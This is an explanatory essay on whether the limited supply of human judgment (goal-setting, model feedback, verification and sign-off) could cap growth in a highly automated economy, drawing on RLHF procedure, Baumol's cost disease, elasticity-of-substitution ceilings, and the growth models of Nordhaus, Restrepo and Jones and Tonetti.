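# Could the supply of human judgment constrain growth in a highly automated economy?

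## What human judgment is, and what it would mean for it to limit growth

In debates about the economics of artificial intelligence (AI), human judgment means the time people spend choosing goals, grading the outputs of AI models, checking finished work, approving it, and taking responsibility for it. Machines are taking over more of the production between those steps, and a company can buy computers far faster than it can find experienced people. Some economists therefore expect judgment to become the input that limits growth in a highly automated economy, as a shortage of land can limit farming. Others think machines already supply judgment in abundance. The two camps often mean different things by "judgment", so this section begins with a particular job.

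### One contract, four kinds of judgment

Suppose a company wants to license software from a supplier and has an AI model draft the contract. This is already an ordinary use of AI. Microsoft added contract drafting and review to its office software in October 2026, and Ambrogi (2026), in *Microsoft Launches Copilot for Legal*, counted Microsoft as the fourth big AI company in five months to build tools for lawyers. The model produces the draft quickly, so people spend their time on the rest of the work.

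Somebody must set the company's goals by deciding how long to commit to this supplier, how much risk to accept if the software fails, and which terms to give up for a lower price. A model can lay out the options and predict which one the company would choose, but the right answer depends on what the owners and managers want, so more knowledge of contract law is not enough to determine it.

Long before the company asked for anything, lawyers read and marked contracts written by earlier models. Mercor, a start-up that supplies AI companies with expert labour, recruits for such work. Its notice *Legal Expert (J.D./LL.B.)* offers licensed lawyers $100 to $150 an hour to write reference answers and grade model-drafted contracts, judging for instance whether a clause really has its stated effect. Their standards go into a rubric, a written list of criteria for scoring outputs. The reference answers,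 grades and rubrics are all forms of human feedback.

Then somebody checks whether the model has left a data protection clause out of the new draft, and whether the cap on liability matches what the managers agreed. This is verification, which means finding out whether a finished output is correct and does what the company wanted. Last, a person with the power to bind the company signs. This is authorisation, and the person who gives it is responsible if the deal goes wrong.

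One person may do several of these things in an afternoon, but they can easily be separated. A junior lawyer can verify a contract that only a director has the power to sign, and the director can sign it without reading it. Grading a draft for Mercor looks like checking one for a client, but the grade changes a model, while the check decides what happens to a single document. Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026) argue in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* that writers commonly confuse setting preferences with the skill of verification. The difference matters for the future supply of both, because people can lose the skill of checking if they stop practising it, but it is harder to see how they would forget what they want.

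### How a model learns from human feedback

After its initial training, a language model only continues the text it is given. Developers use several methods to turn it into an assistant. A well-known one is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains the model to produce outputs that people rate highly. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) set out the standard procedure, used at OpenAI, in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. They hired about 40 contractors, who first wrote example answers to some 13,000 prompts. The model learned to imitate these answers.

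Next came comparisons. For about 33,000 prompts the contractors ranked between four and nine of the model's answers from best to worst. A ranking of four answers contains six pairs and a ranking of nine contains thirty-six, so one sitting yields a good deal of preference data, meaning records of which of two outputs a person prefers. The team used the pairs to train a second model, the reward model, which takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number, r. Training adjusts these numbers until they predict people's choices between answers A and B by the rule

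probability that a person prefers A to B = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)).

Equal numbers mean even odds. If A leads by one point, the chance that a person prefers it is about 73%.

The last step is reinforcement learning. The language model answers a prompt, the reward model scores the answer, and the training procedure makes high-scoring answers more likely, with a penalty for drifting too far from the model's earlier behaviour. Ouyang and colleagues ran this step on 31,000 prompts without human labels, using the reward model's scores in place of the contractors' judgments.

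The reward model was a fair stand-in for the contractors' judgment. Two contractors agreed on which answer was better about 73% of the time, and reward models trained on some contractors' choices predicted the others' choices about 70% of the time. But the models had learned the contractors' taste, and the test didn't check whether the answers would work in practice, such as whether a contract would hold up in court.

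RLHF is now one stage of a longer training process. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes it alongside imitation of good answers and training on verifiable rewards, which are scores from an automatic check such as a software test. A program can't test whether a contract works by running it, which is one reason there is a market for rubrics written by lawyers.

### Inputs for each model and inputs for each output

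Mercor pays a lawyer once for grading a draft, and the grade may then shape every contract the finished model writes, however many there are. Lambert explains that preference data work best when the answers come from the current family of models, because each family writes differently, and that a batch a developer cannot use promptly tends to go stale. Developers therefore have to pay for new feedback with each generation of models and each new field of work, but not with each contract. A shortage of graders could delay better models and so slow growth, but it could not by itself make the number of contracts depend on the number of lawyers.

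Requiring a person to read and sign every contract can limit growth, because twice as many contracts take twice as many hours. But companies can change that rule. Dynamic Business' *Tech Tuesday*, a buying guide to contract software, describes tools that approve an agreement with no person involved if it complies with the customer's standards, though the guide describes what such products can do, not how often companies let them do it. Something similar happens in programming. New users of Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, let it act without asking permission in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users give it more freedom, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. In each case, a person approves a policy once and the software applies it many times. Someone is still responsible for the results,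 and that responsibility grows with every contract, but the hours they spend don't have to grow with it.

Goal-setting and verification fall somewhere between a training label and a signature in how much work one human judgment can cover. One set of negotiating instructions can apply to a thousand routine contracts, but an unusual deal will require new decisions. A checker can read every draft, a sample, or only the clauses that could ruin the company. How much work an hour of human judgment can cover is an empirical question, and there are some early figures from programming. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions. People made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build and what would count as done, but only about 20% of the decisions on how to carry out the plan. Each instruction from a person led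 to about ten actions by the software on average, and sometimes more than a hundred.

### Dearer judgment, slower growth, or a ceiling

People use similar wording for three different claims about scarce judgment: that judgment becomes more valuable as machine work gets cheaper, that scarce judgment slows growth, and that it puts an upper limit on output. The third claim is the strongest, and evidence for the first should not be used to support it, though it often is.

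An invented example shows the difference. Suppose a lawyer spends six hours drafting a contract and one hour checking and signing it. If a model does the drafting at almost no cost, the lawyer can finish seven contracts in the same seven hours. A model that drafts twice as fast would not raise that number, because each contract still takes the lawyer an hour to check and sign.

An hour of checking now yields a finished contract, whereas before it completed only the last seventh of the work on one. The price of checking may well rise, unless all the lawyers who used to draft switch to checking and bid it down again. The economists Ajay Agrawal, Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb popularised the general idea that AI makes prediction cheap, while judgment, which complements it, is expensive. *Institutions for the Post-Scarcity of Judgment* (2026) calls their view a near-consensus. But their view is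 about price, and the price of judgment can be high even while the economy is booming. Mercor's rate of $150 an hour is evidence that somebody wants lawyers' opinions, but we can infer very little from it about whether the economy is running short of them.

Human judgment could slow growth in the quantity of output without stopping it. Suppose every contract needs a lawyer's check, the number of lawyers stays fixed, and better tools let each lawyer check 3% more contracts every year. The number of contracts then grows by 3% a year, however fast drafting improves. That is a serious drag if machines could otherwise have doubled production every year, but after a century there would still be about nineteen times as many contracts.

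For a ceiling, much more has to go wrong. Hours of judgment and output per hour of judgment must both stop growing, and no amount of machine work can make up for the shortage (economists would say that the elasticity of substitution between judgment and machine work is below 1). Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) come close to this position in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*. They hold that society's capacity for verification caps the value it can get from AI agents, though they also think investment can raise that capacity.

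### The argument for a constraint

With the claims apart, the case for thinking that judgment will hold back growth comes down to four premises:

1. Production needs human judgment.
2. Machines cannot supply it.
3. The amount needed rises with output.
4. The supply of it grows slowly.

The argument needs all four to hold together, but one kind of judgment is enough. If grading, checking and planning all became free while the law still required a human signature on each contract, companies would have to wait for signatures.

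The claim that production needs human judgment at all would look false if companies dropped the human step and saw no rise in disputes or insurance premiums and no loss of customers. Some experiments already suggest that verification may not need a person. Margondai and colleagues draw on a meta-analysis of 106 experiments in which people and AI systems made decisions together. The pair did better than either alone when the person was the stronger partner, but about half a standard deviation worse than the AI alone when the AI was stronger. Most of those experiments used older and simpler systems, and their results varied widely, so the figure may not apply to current models. However, a later trial with GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, fits the pattern. Physicians scored 76% on diagnostic reasoning with the model and 74% without it, while the model alone scored 92%. These results don't settle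 whether authorisation needs a person, because a hospital may want someone to answer for a diagnosis even if that person makes the diagnosis worse.

The most disputed premise is that machines cannot supply judgment. An AI checker would count against it if it caught as many faults as human experts when tested against what later happened, such as which contracts ended in litigation. Agreement with the experts is weaker evidence, because a model can learn to copy their mistakes. *Institutions for the Post-Scarcity of Judgment* argues that machines already supply judgment, since a model that ranks job applicants or writes a legal brief produces "competent-looking judgment" at almost no cost. That phrase leaves open whether the judgment is actually competent. The same paper lists verification among the things that stay scarce, along with legitimacy and reliable knowledge of where a document came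 from. If checking counts as judgment, the paper disagrees with Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb less than its title suggests. *Judgement in the Age of Jev* (2026) calls the choice between abundant and scarce judgment "too coarse", which seems right. For authorisation, a better model might make no difference. The premise would fail there if legislatures and courts let a machine's approval stand, with its maker or an insurer bearing the loss.

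Whether a growing economy needs more human judgment depends on output per hour of judgment. If that rises as fast as total output, people can go on directing the economy in the same number of hours. In Anthropic's data, a prompt from a novice set off about five actions and 600 words of output, while a prompt from an expert set off twelve actions and 3,200 words, which suggests that better judgment can direct more work. The gap is much smaller when Anthropic controls for kind of work, value of task, occupation and other factors. Each step up its five-point scale of expertise then goes with 13% more output per prompt, or about 1.6 times as much at the top as at the bottom, compared with more than five times in the raw figures. Words per prompt also measure only the software's activity and omit the time a person may spend reading the output.

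Finally, the supply of human judgment may not always grow slowly. In the contract example, automating the drafting frees six hours of a lawyer's time for every hour that checking takes, which is a large increase but happens only once. Pay can also attract people. The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026) reports that Mercor pays 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day. But some of this only moves judgment from one use to another, since a lawyer who spends an hour grading drafts for an AI company does not spend that hour checking contracts for a client. Pay across all uses would therefore be a better test. If employers wanted several times as many hours of skilled checking and the hourly rate barely changed, it would be hard to maintain that the supply grows slowly.

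## How a scarce input slows or caps growth

Even if all four premises are true, they don't determine how much a shortage of judgment would limit growth. It might cap output at twice its present level or at a hundred thousand times that level, and the second cap would hardly matter to anyone alive today. We can distinguish these cases with a little algebra, based on an older idea from an economist who was trying to explain why big American cities kept running out of money.

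### Baumol's slow sector

Baumol (1967), in *Macroeconomics of Unbalanced Growth*, divided the economy into two sectors. In one, which includes most manufacturing, invention and machinery raise output per hour of work at a steady rate. In the other, output per hour hardly changes because the labour itself is what the customer wants. Parents, for example, care how many pupils share a teacher, whereas someone buying an air conditioner does not care how many hours of work went into it.

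The famous illustration is a string quartet. It comes from a 1966 book on the performing arts that Baumol wrote with William Bowen, and New Music USA's *New Music Economics (Part 2)* quotes the passage: nobody has found a way to perform a 45-minute Schubert quartet with much less than three hours of labour, four players at 45 minutes each. (The 1967 paper has a horn quintet instead.)

Wages in the two sectors have to rise roughly together, or the musicians will eventually leave for better-paid work. Suppose that factory productivity and everyone's wages rise by 2% a year, while musicians' productivity stays the same. The labour cost of a factory good then doesn't change, but the labour cost of a concert rises by 2% a year for as long as the factories keep improving. Concerts become more expensive only because other work has become more productive, which economists call Baumol's cost disease.

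Whether cost disease slows the whole economy depends on how buyers respond. If people spend a fixed fraction of their income on concerts, they hear fewer concerts relative to the goods they buy. The slow sector's share of spending stays the same, and growth doesn't decline. Baumol thought that hand-worked furniture and stately homes had followed roughly this pattern, surviving as luxuries or hardly at all. But people don't give up education so easily. If they insist on as much teaching as before for every factory good they buy, the slow sector takes a growing share of spending and workers, and its stagnant productivity increasingly slows overall growth.

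Baumol worked out this last case exactly. Let r be the growth rate of productivity in the fast sector, and K the number of slow-sector workers for each fast-sector worker at the start. With a fixed labour force and a fixed ratio between the two outputs, the economy after t years grows at the rate

r / (1 + K·e^(rt)),

which falls towards zero. Suppose, for example, that r is 3% and that a tenth of workers start in the slow sector. The economy begins by growing at 2.7% a year. After fifty years a third of workers are in the slow sector and growth is down to 2.0%. After a century the figures are 69% and 0.9%, and after two centuries growth is below 0.1%. Output never exceeds ten times its starting level.

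Having ten times as much teaching and ten times as many air conditioners is still a great improvement. Coey (2025) makes this point about AI, arguing that large parts of the economy can be transformed and living standards can rise a lot even while aggregate growth is stagnant. The slowdown in the example also takes generations, partly because anyone can move into the slow sector. Checking contracts is slow-sector work too, but a factory worker can't take it up next week. If the hours of judgment are hard to expand, growth reaches the limit sooner, and how soon depends on how well machine work can substitute for judgment.

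### A formula for the ceiling

Economists describe such cases with a production function that has a constant elasticity of substitution. With two inputs, it is

Y = [(1 − s)·M^ρ + s·H^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ.

Y is output and M is machine input. H is effective judgment, the hours people spend on judgment multiplied by output per hour of judgment. M and H both start at 1, so Y does too. If each input is paid what its last unit adds to output, s is judgment's share of costs at the start.

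The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how much companies change their mix of inputs when relative prices change. If σ is 0.5 and judgment becomes 10% more expensive relative to machine work, companies use about 5% less judgment per unit of machine work, so they spend more on judgment relative to machine work. A law firm might substitute machine work for judgment by having five models draft the same contract and sending a lawyer only the clauses on which the drafts differ. If σ were zero, no such substitution would be possible, and each contract would need a fixed hour of a lawyer's time.

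To find the ceiling, hold H at 1 and let M grow without limit. When σ is below 1, ρ is negative, so M^ρ is a fraction that shrinks towards zero as M grows. The machine term drops out and leaves

Y = s^(1/ρ) = s^(−σ/(1−σ)).

When σ is exactly 1, the formula becomes Y = M^(1−s)·H^s, and more machine input always raises output, with diminishing returns but no ceiling. When σ is above 1, output also has no ceiling, and the economy could produce something with no judgment at all.

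The table below gives the results when judgment starts at 5% of costs (an illustrative figure), effective judgment stays fixed and machine input doubles every year. The table reports output as a multiple of its starting level.

| σ | Ceiling on output | Output after five years | Judgment's cost share after five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2.1 | 2.1 | almost 100% |
| 0.5 | 20 | 12.5 | 63% |
| 0.8 | 160,000 | 24.5 | 11% |
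| 1 | none | 26.9 | 5% |

The height of the ceiling on output matters more than whether one exists. With σ at 0.8, an economy is hard to distinguish from one with no ceiling for the first five years. With σ at 0.2, output is within 2% of its ceiling after two years. The claim that judgment and machine work are complements therefore settles very little without an estimate of how strongly they complement each other, though writers on this subject often treat that claim as conclusive.

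A hard ceiling on output can still allow very fast growth before output nears it. In the middle case, with σ at 0.5, output rises by 90% in the first year and by 37% in the fifth, and no country has ever sustained growth like that. By the tenth year output is 19.6 times its starting level, but growth has fallen below 2%, as in an ordinary slow-growing economy. Someone who looked only at the first few years would conclude that judgment was no constraint.

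At any moment, the growth rate of output is an average of the growth rates of the two inputs, weighted by their cost shares. Near the ceiling, nearly all the weight is on judgment, so output grows about as fast as H. The growth rate of H is the growth rate of hours plus the growth rate of output per hour of judgment. The ceiling rises at the same rate as H.

### What a binding input should cost

If judgment is a binding constraint while machine input surges, its share of costs should rise, which could be tested. In the same model, that share is s·(Y/H)^((1−σ)/σ). With σ at 0.5 and H fixed at 1, this equals 5% times output, so the share is about 63% when output has grown 12.5-fold and 100% at the ceiling.

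A rising price for human judgment doesn't by itself show that its scarcity will cap growth. With an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 1, pay for an hour of judgment rises 27-fold in five years, in line with output, but judgment's share of costs stays constant and output has no ceiling. With σ at 0.5, pay rises more than 150-fold, and spending on judgment grows faster than spending on everything else. Total spending on human data for training models is therefore a better indicator of a constraint than a lawyer's hourly rate.

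The test can mislead because s can rise without any underlying scarcity. A professional body that restricts entry can push up the share of its members' work, and a new law that requires more checks would raise s directly. A small share today is also weak evidence against a future constraint, since judgment in the example begins at 5% and matters a great deal within a few years. The trend in s is more informative, but only over a period when machine input is growing much faster than judgment.

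Computers offer a test of this, because they are an input that has become abundant. If σ is below 1, the share of GDP going to an input that becomes extremely cheap should stay small or shrink, however much of it people use. *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, a set of lecture slides by Charles Jones (2025), plots the share of GDP that went to information technology from 1985 to 2025. The share stays below 3.5% throughout because prices fell so fast, and Jones concludes that σ is below 1. His *AI and Our Economic Future* makes the same point with transistors. A desktop computer has 100 million times as many transistors as people had access to in the 1970s, but its owner is not 100 million times more productive. I put some weight on this evidence, though it compares computers with everything else in the economy, and judgment is only a small part of everything else.

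### When machines take over more of the tasks

The formula above holds s fixed, as if the division of tasks between people and machines never changed. Aghion, Jones and Jones (2019), in a chapter also called *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, let it change. They model production as many tasks, all necessary, with σ between tasks below 1. Machines do the automated tasks, and people do the rest. The human tasks are the weak links, because their low output limits total output however productive the other tasks become.

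Two opposing forces then affect the cost shares. Each newly automated task moves spending from people to machines. But machines also become more plentiful, which makes their output cheaper relative to human work and moves spending back towards people. Either force can be stronger, and Aghion and colleagues admit that the outcome depends on details of automation that economists know too little about.

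In one of their simulations, machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining human tasks every year. Labour still earns about two-thirds of GDP even though people end up with almost nothing left to do, and the economy settles into steady growth with a fixed number of workers. This happens because the same workforce is concentrated on fewer and fewer tasks, so the labour available for each one grows exponentially. The result holds only if automation is the only kind of technical progress and is not too fast. If machines take over tasks quickly enough, capital's share goes to 100%.

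This means that the ceiling scarce judgment places on output can rise. With σ at 0.5, halving the share of tasks that need people raises the ceiling fourfold, because each remaining task gets twice as many people and half as many tasks hold output back. For example, lawyers might once have checked every clause of a contract, then only the unusual clauses, and then only the clauses that no court has yet interpreted. As long as that narrowing continues, a fixed number of lawyers can support growth without end. If it stops because machines never take over some of the work, the ceiling stops rising and eventually limits growth.

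Aghion and colleagues find the same pattern in research. If machines do every task involved in producing new ideas, their equations can give infinite output in finite time, which economists call a singularity. If even one essential part of research stays human and σ is below 1, the number of researchers again limits the pace. They also point out that the limiting input may not be human labor. Computers have become about a hundred billion times faster since the Second World War, while power plants have improved only modestly and are limited by the laws of thermodynamics. They argue that growth depends on "what is essential and yet hard to improve". If energy ran short first, human judgment could be essential without ever limiting growth.

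### Nordhaus's tests

Nordhaus (2017), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, looked in American data for signs that growth was about to escape such limits. His working definition of a singularity was economic growth above 20% a year. His model has two inputs, labour and a rapidly improving stock of information capital, and the outcome again depends on σ. If σ is below 1, growth in output per person tends to zero. In a simulation with σ at 1.25 and capital improving by 10% a year, growth takes off after about seventy years.

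Nordhaus began with consumers, because Baumol's cost disease would disappear if they moved their spending towards the goods that were getting cheaper. Using American figures for 89 categories of consumption since 1929, he found that the categories whose prices fell fastest tended instead to lose a little of their share of spending. This slows growth in total consumption by only about 0.1% a year, so on this evidence the cost disease has been real but very mild.

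He then set out six tests on the production side.

| What should happen as a singularity approaches | What Nordhaus found | Result |
|---|---|---|
| σ between labour and capital is above 1 | Close to 1 | Ambiguous |
| Productivity growth speeds up | It peaked in the 1950s and was 1.0% a year in 2000–2014 | Negative |
| Capital's share of income rises | Up by nearly half a percentage point a year since 2000 | Positive |
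| Capital grows ever faster relative to output | The ratio of capital to output fell slowly | Negative |
| Information capital becomes a larger part of all capital | It did, but slowly | Positive |
| Unmeasured gains from computing show up in other industries | No broad acceleration | Negative |

Nordhaus concluded that the singularity was not near. Even the two positive results put it far away. In his simulation, growth passes 20% a year when capital's share of income reaches about 80%, which would happen around 2100 if the share kept rising at its recent pace. The share of information capital would take more than a century to rise far enough.

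His data end in 2015, before the current generation of AI, and extrapolating in a straight line from slow decades can't predict a sudden change. One participant in *Are we approaching the singularity?*, an online forum discussion of the paper, objected that it relies on fairly little, short-term data and a very opinionated model of technological change. That objection seems fair, and the tests are more useful as a list of things to keep measuring than as a forecast.

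Labour's share of income has fallen, which counts against the view that human work in general is already the binding input. Capital per worker has grown for decades, so if σ were below 1 and the division of tasks fixed, labour's share should have risen. Nordhaus warns that housing and mismeasurement may explain part of the fall. Automation could also explain it, since the income from a task goes to capital when machines take the task over. The share earned by judgment could still have risen while labour's share as a whole fell, but the national accounts don't measure it separately.

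### If computers can do the bottleneck work

People still have to do some essential work in the models so far. In *We Won't be Missed* (2025), Restrepo, an economist at Yale who sits on Anthropic's economic advisory council, examines what happens if no essential work requires people. He assumes that artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrives, meaning that computers can do every kind of economically valuable work with a finite amount of computing. He also assumes that the world's stock of computing grows without limit. Some tasks may still take so much computing that it makes more sense to leave them to people.

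Restrepo calls work a bottleneck if it has to expand for the economy to keep growing, or else its value rises without limit. Supplementary work can stay fixed while output grows, without its value rising endlessly. His possible bottlenecks include energy production, science and decision making. His examples of supplementary work include crafts, hospitality and, more surprisingly, the work of judges. He offers these only as illustrations, and says the boundary will depend on what people come to want. A bottleneck in his sense need not cap output. In the formula above, judgment is a bottleneck even when σ is 1, because its price rises forever although output has no limit.

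His main result is that computers eventually do all the bottleneck work. Since computers can do everything at a finite cost, output can grow as computing grows. If only people kept doing some bottleneck task, the value of that task would, by definition, rise without limit as output grew. The cost of having a computer do it would not, because the task takes a fixed amount of computing and the price of computing stabilizes. The computer would eventually be cheaper, and companies would switch to it.

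An extension of the earlier example shows how much difference this makes. Keep σ at 0.5, judgment's initial cost share at 5% and machine capacity doubling every year. Suppose that machines can supply judgment, but very inefficiently: to replace all the judgment the economy started with would take a hundred times the machine capacity it started with. For more than five years nobody bothers. Human judgment becomes dearer and dearer, until its cost share reaches about 70%. During the sixth year, with capacity at 44 times its starting level, machine judgment becomes worth buying. From then on output is

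Y = (Q + 100) / 10.3,

where Q is machine capacity as a multiple of its starting level, and the 100 is the contribution of people, measured in the machine capacity they save. After ten years output is 109 times its starting level, compared with 19.6 times when only people could judge. It goes on growing almost as fast as computing does.

Before the switch, judgment and machine work complemented each other, so a shortage of one held back the other. Afterwards, their contributions simply add together. This is Restrepo's general result, and it means growth is no longer limited by human work, because the machine contribution keeps growing while the human one stays fixed. In the example, people's pay stops rising at nearly 200 times its original level, but their share of costs falls from 70% to 9% by the tenth year and continues towards zero. We would therefore expect judgment's share of costs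 to rise under a permanent limit, but also under a temporary one that is about to end.

The scarcity could also end less gradually. In the example, machines could supply judgment all along, and companies waited until they had enough computing to make it worthwhile. Restrepo also considers the case where computing is plentiful but nobody yet knows how to automate the scarce skill. People with that skill then earn a large premium, which disappears abruptly when somebody finds out how to automate the last thing that only they could do.

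All of this describes where an economy ends up, but not when it gets there. Restrepo cites a 2023 estimate that the world's computers could together perform about 10^21 operations per second, and puts a human brain at 10^16 to 10^18. If judgment took as much computing as the brain appears to use, those computers could have replaced between a thousand and a hundred thousand people. Companies have installed many more chips since then, but the comparison suggests that replacing human judgment could take a long time if machine judgment still needed that much computing.

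Restrepo's argument depends mostly on the assumption that every task can be done with a finite amount of computing. He defends it even for therapy and medicine, where patients may want a human being, by arguing that enough computing could make up for the missing human touch. He thinks few parents would keep a sick child from a far better machine doctor. The assumption is plausible for verification and for any other judgment whose value lies in being right. It doesn't hold for a signature that the law requires from a person. If every new contract needs such a signature, the formula with the ceiling applies, and H is the number of contracts that people are able and willing to answer for.

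## What calibrated growth models predict

The growth examples so far used invented numbers. To estimate how much scarce human work slows a real economy, economists need to know how quickly machines have taken over tasks, how quickly people have got better at the rest, and how much a shortage in one task holds back the others. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, estimate all three for the United States and then simulate the economy's future growth. Their paper is a preliminary draft, and its numbers have changed between versions. The figures below come from Version 0.4, dated 29 March 2026, except for a few from other drafts and talks.

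### Dating seventy years of automation

The model treats production as a fixed list of necessary tasks. Tilling the soil, for instance, is one task whether a farmhand, an ox or a satellite-guided tractor does it. Within a task, machines can replace people completely:

output of a task = a × machines + b × workers,

where a and b are the productivity of machines and of people at that task. Companies use whichever is cheaper. Between tasks replacement is hard, and Jones and Tonetti set σ at 0.3.

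A company automates a task once machines cost no more than the workers, so the switch saves almost nothing at first. The gain comes later, as the machines improve much faster than the workers would have. To illustrate how slowly workers improve, Jones and Tonetti write that today's college graduates are "probably not much better" than those of 1950 at inverting a matrix or writing an essay without a computer.

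Statistical agencies keep no record of when machines took over each task, so Jones and Tonetti used Deep Research, a ChatGPT tool that searches for sources and writes reports, to estimate it. The tool listed 100 or more tasks that had been essential to a sector throughout the period and that people could in principle do, then estimated what fraction of each task machines were doing in each decade. On average, machines did a third of the tasks in private business in 1950, 55% in 1975, 72% in 2000 and 81% in 2023. Each year they took over about 1.7% of the tasks that people were still doing.

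For this calculation, Jones and Tonetti also assume that the tasks machines take over use, on average, at least as much labour as the tasks that stay with people. They justify this with Moravec's paradox, the observation that tasks that are hard for people, such as long calculations, tend to be easy for machines, and vice versa. The assumption matters because workers who lose one task move to the remaining ones and raise output there. If companies had mostly automated tasks that took few workers, the method would overstate automation's contribution.

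Total factor productivity is the part of output growth that extra machinery and extra work do not explain. In private business it rose by 1.2% a year between 1950 and 2023. On these estimates, people's improvement at their tasks and all other non-machine sources combined contributed nothing, while machines improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people. If companies had stopped handing new tasks to machines in 1950, but machines had kept improving at the tasks they already did, at least 87% of the productivity growth up to 2023 would not have happened. Machines would have become much better at a third of the work, but the other two-thirds would have held back overall growth.

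The 87% depends heavily on σ. It falls to 57% when σ is 0.1 and rises to 134% when σ is 0.5, which would mean that productivity had fallen. ChatGPT's dates matter even more. If machines took over tasks at half the estimated rate, the minimum gap between machines and people shrinks from 3.6 points a year to 0.1, and Jones and Tonetti give no figure for the frozen economy in that case. The January 2026 draft of the paper called the use of ChatGPT the key "weak link" in the results. The printed prompt for the car industry asks about the fraction of farms that had automated each task, presumably left over from the agriculture prompt.

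### Two simulations

To project future growth, Jones and Tonetti add research to the model. Some output pays for research, which produces ideas that improve machines a lot and people a little. Better machines take over more tasks and raise output, which leaves more to spend on research.

Two simulations of this loop differ in how fast machines improve relative to people. If the historical rate for private business continues, growth starts at 2% a year and reaches only 2.5% by 2075. Income per person in 2060 is 13% higher than if growth had stayed at 2%. If machines everywhere improve as they have in the computer industry, where they improved 9.5 percentage points a year faster than people, growth passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. Income in the model then becomes infinite shortly before 2060, at which point the equations no longer describe a real economy because they include no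 limits on energy or land.

The date of 2060 also calls for caution, because the computer-industry simulation begins in 2020 with growth of 4.2%, about twice the normal American rate, and so did not match the real economy even at the start. A safer reading is that income would explode about forty years after machines throughout the economy began to improve like computers.

Jones and Tonetti also vary whether machines eventually do every task, because past data can't settle that question. If machines do, growth explodes at either speed of automation. If 3% of tasks stay human for good, growth eventually falls to 0.5% a year, the rate at which people improve at those tasks. At the historical speed, the two paths look the same for the next 75 years, so whether some judgment must always be human would make almost no difference to growth this century. At the computer industry's speed, it would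 determine the path of growth in the 2050s.

Other versions give somewhat different numbers. The January draft put income 19% above trend by 2060. Balsinde (2026), in *Past Automation and Future AI*, reports that Jones and Tonetti said in a February talk that infinite income was about two centuries away even with full automation. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, a set of slides from May, shows slightly faster growth than the March draft at the historical speed, and noticeably faster growth at the computer industry's. The acceleration still takes decades in all of these versions, but their differences are a reason not to rely on any single percentage.

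### What does the slowing

Whether growth explodes depends on the strength of the loop from output to ideas and back, which Jones and Tonetti call Φ. Below 1, growth settles at a steady rate. Above 1, it accelerates without limit. They give an approximation that shows where the brakes are:

Φ ≈ (p + x / (1 − σ)) / g.

Here p is the rate at which people improve at their tasks, x is the share of remaining human tasks that machines take over each year, and g is the economy's initial growth rate, 3%.

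The model assumes people improve slowly, with p at 0.5% a year, a figure Jones and Tonetti say they chose by introspection. Far more of the growth comes from people concentrating on fewer tasks, which adds about 2.4% a year when x is 1.7% and σ is 0.3. Φ is then close to 1. With x at 4%, as in the computer industry, Φ is about 2.

The pace of automation also determines how long the weak links last. Automating half of the tasks people still do takes about forty years at 1.7% a year and seventeen at 4%. Even with Φ at 2, the explosion takes about forty years to arrive in the full simulation, compared with 23 in a simplified equation without the full list of tasks.

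The elasticity, σ, matters as much as the pace of automation. If σ were 0.5 and nothing else changed, the formula would give a Φ of 1.3 at the historical pace, and growth would eventually explode in that case too. A proper recalibration would change other numbers as well, so 1.3 is only a rough guide. Still, a change in σ well within the range economists disagree over can determine whether growth is steady or explosive.

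### How large is σ?

Nobody has directly measured σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks, for the whole economy. Jones and Tonetti start from the elasticity between capital and labour, which economists have estimated many times. In a 2022 meta-analysis, Gechert and colleagues argue for an average of 0.3. Young's estimates from 2025 are around 0.4 to 0.5, and Oberfield and Raval's from 2021 are between 0.5 and 0.7. These should be upper limits for σ, because when wages rise companies can also move whole tasks from people to machines, which raises the measured elasticity above σ.

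Computers' share of private business income has fallen from about 4.3% at the end of the dot-com boom to 3.0%. This suggests a σ below 1, as did the data on computers in Jones's lecture slides from 2025.

Some evidence supports higher values of σ. In *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) use 0.5, which goes back to an estimate across three broad groups of occupations, and they note that published estimates range from below 1 to above 1. The Jones here is again Charles Jones, who has used two different values of σ in one year. Nordhaus reads the American data as implying a value close to 1 between labour and capital, which is also hard to reconcile with 0.3.

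To see what is at stake, suppose machines could do some share s of the economy's work, measured by cost, without limit and for free. With everything else unchanged, output would be multiplied by

(1 / (1 − s))^(σ/(1−σ)).

This is the earlier formula for the ceiling, with judgment replaced by all the work that machines cannot do. The table applies it to software (about 2% of GDP), all cognitive work (a third, by Jones and Tonetti's estimate), and everything except a remaining 5%.

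| σ | Unlimited software | Unlimited cognitive work | Everything but 5% unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.01 times | 1.19 times | 3.6 times |
| 0.5 | 1.02 times | 1.5 times | 20 times |
| 0.75 | 1.06 times | 3.4 times | 8,000 times |

Jones has since published similar calculations. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) reports one in which AI replaces all cognitive labour, assumed to be half of the economy's inputs, and GDP rises by only 19%. The formula gives this result when σ is 0.2.

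None of these estimates measures how easily machines can replace human judgment in particular. The elasticity between capital and labour is an average over everything people do, and lawyers who check contracts are a tiny part of that. Replacing a lawyer's check with more machine work could be much easier than average, while replacing the lawyer's signature could be much harder.

### How much of the brake is judgment

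The tasks that Jones and Tonetti leave to people include all the physical and personal work that machines cannot yet do, so the slow simulation is not a forecast of what scarce judgment alone will do. Their examples of work likely to stay human for several decades are calming a patient with dementia at night, rewiring a renovated building, running a kindergarten class, playing professional sport and negotiating a delicate business deal. Only the negotiation is mainly judgment in the sense of choosing goals or approving a result. Their list of tasks for the car industry includes management, but also engine assembly and fitting windshields.

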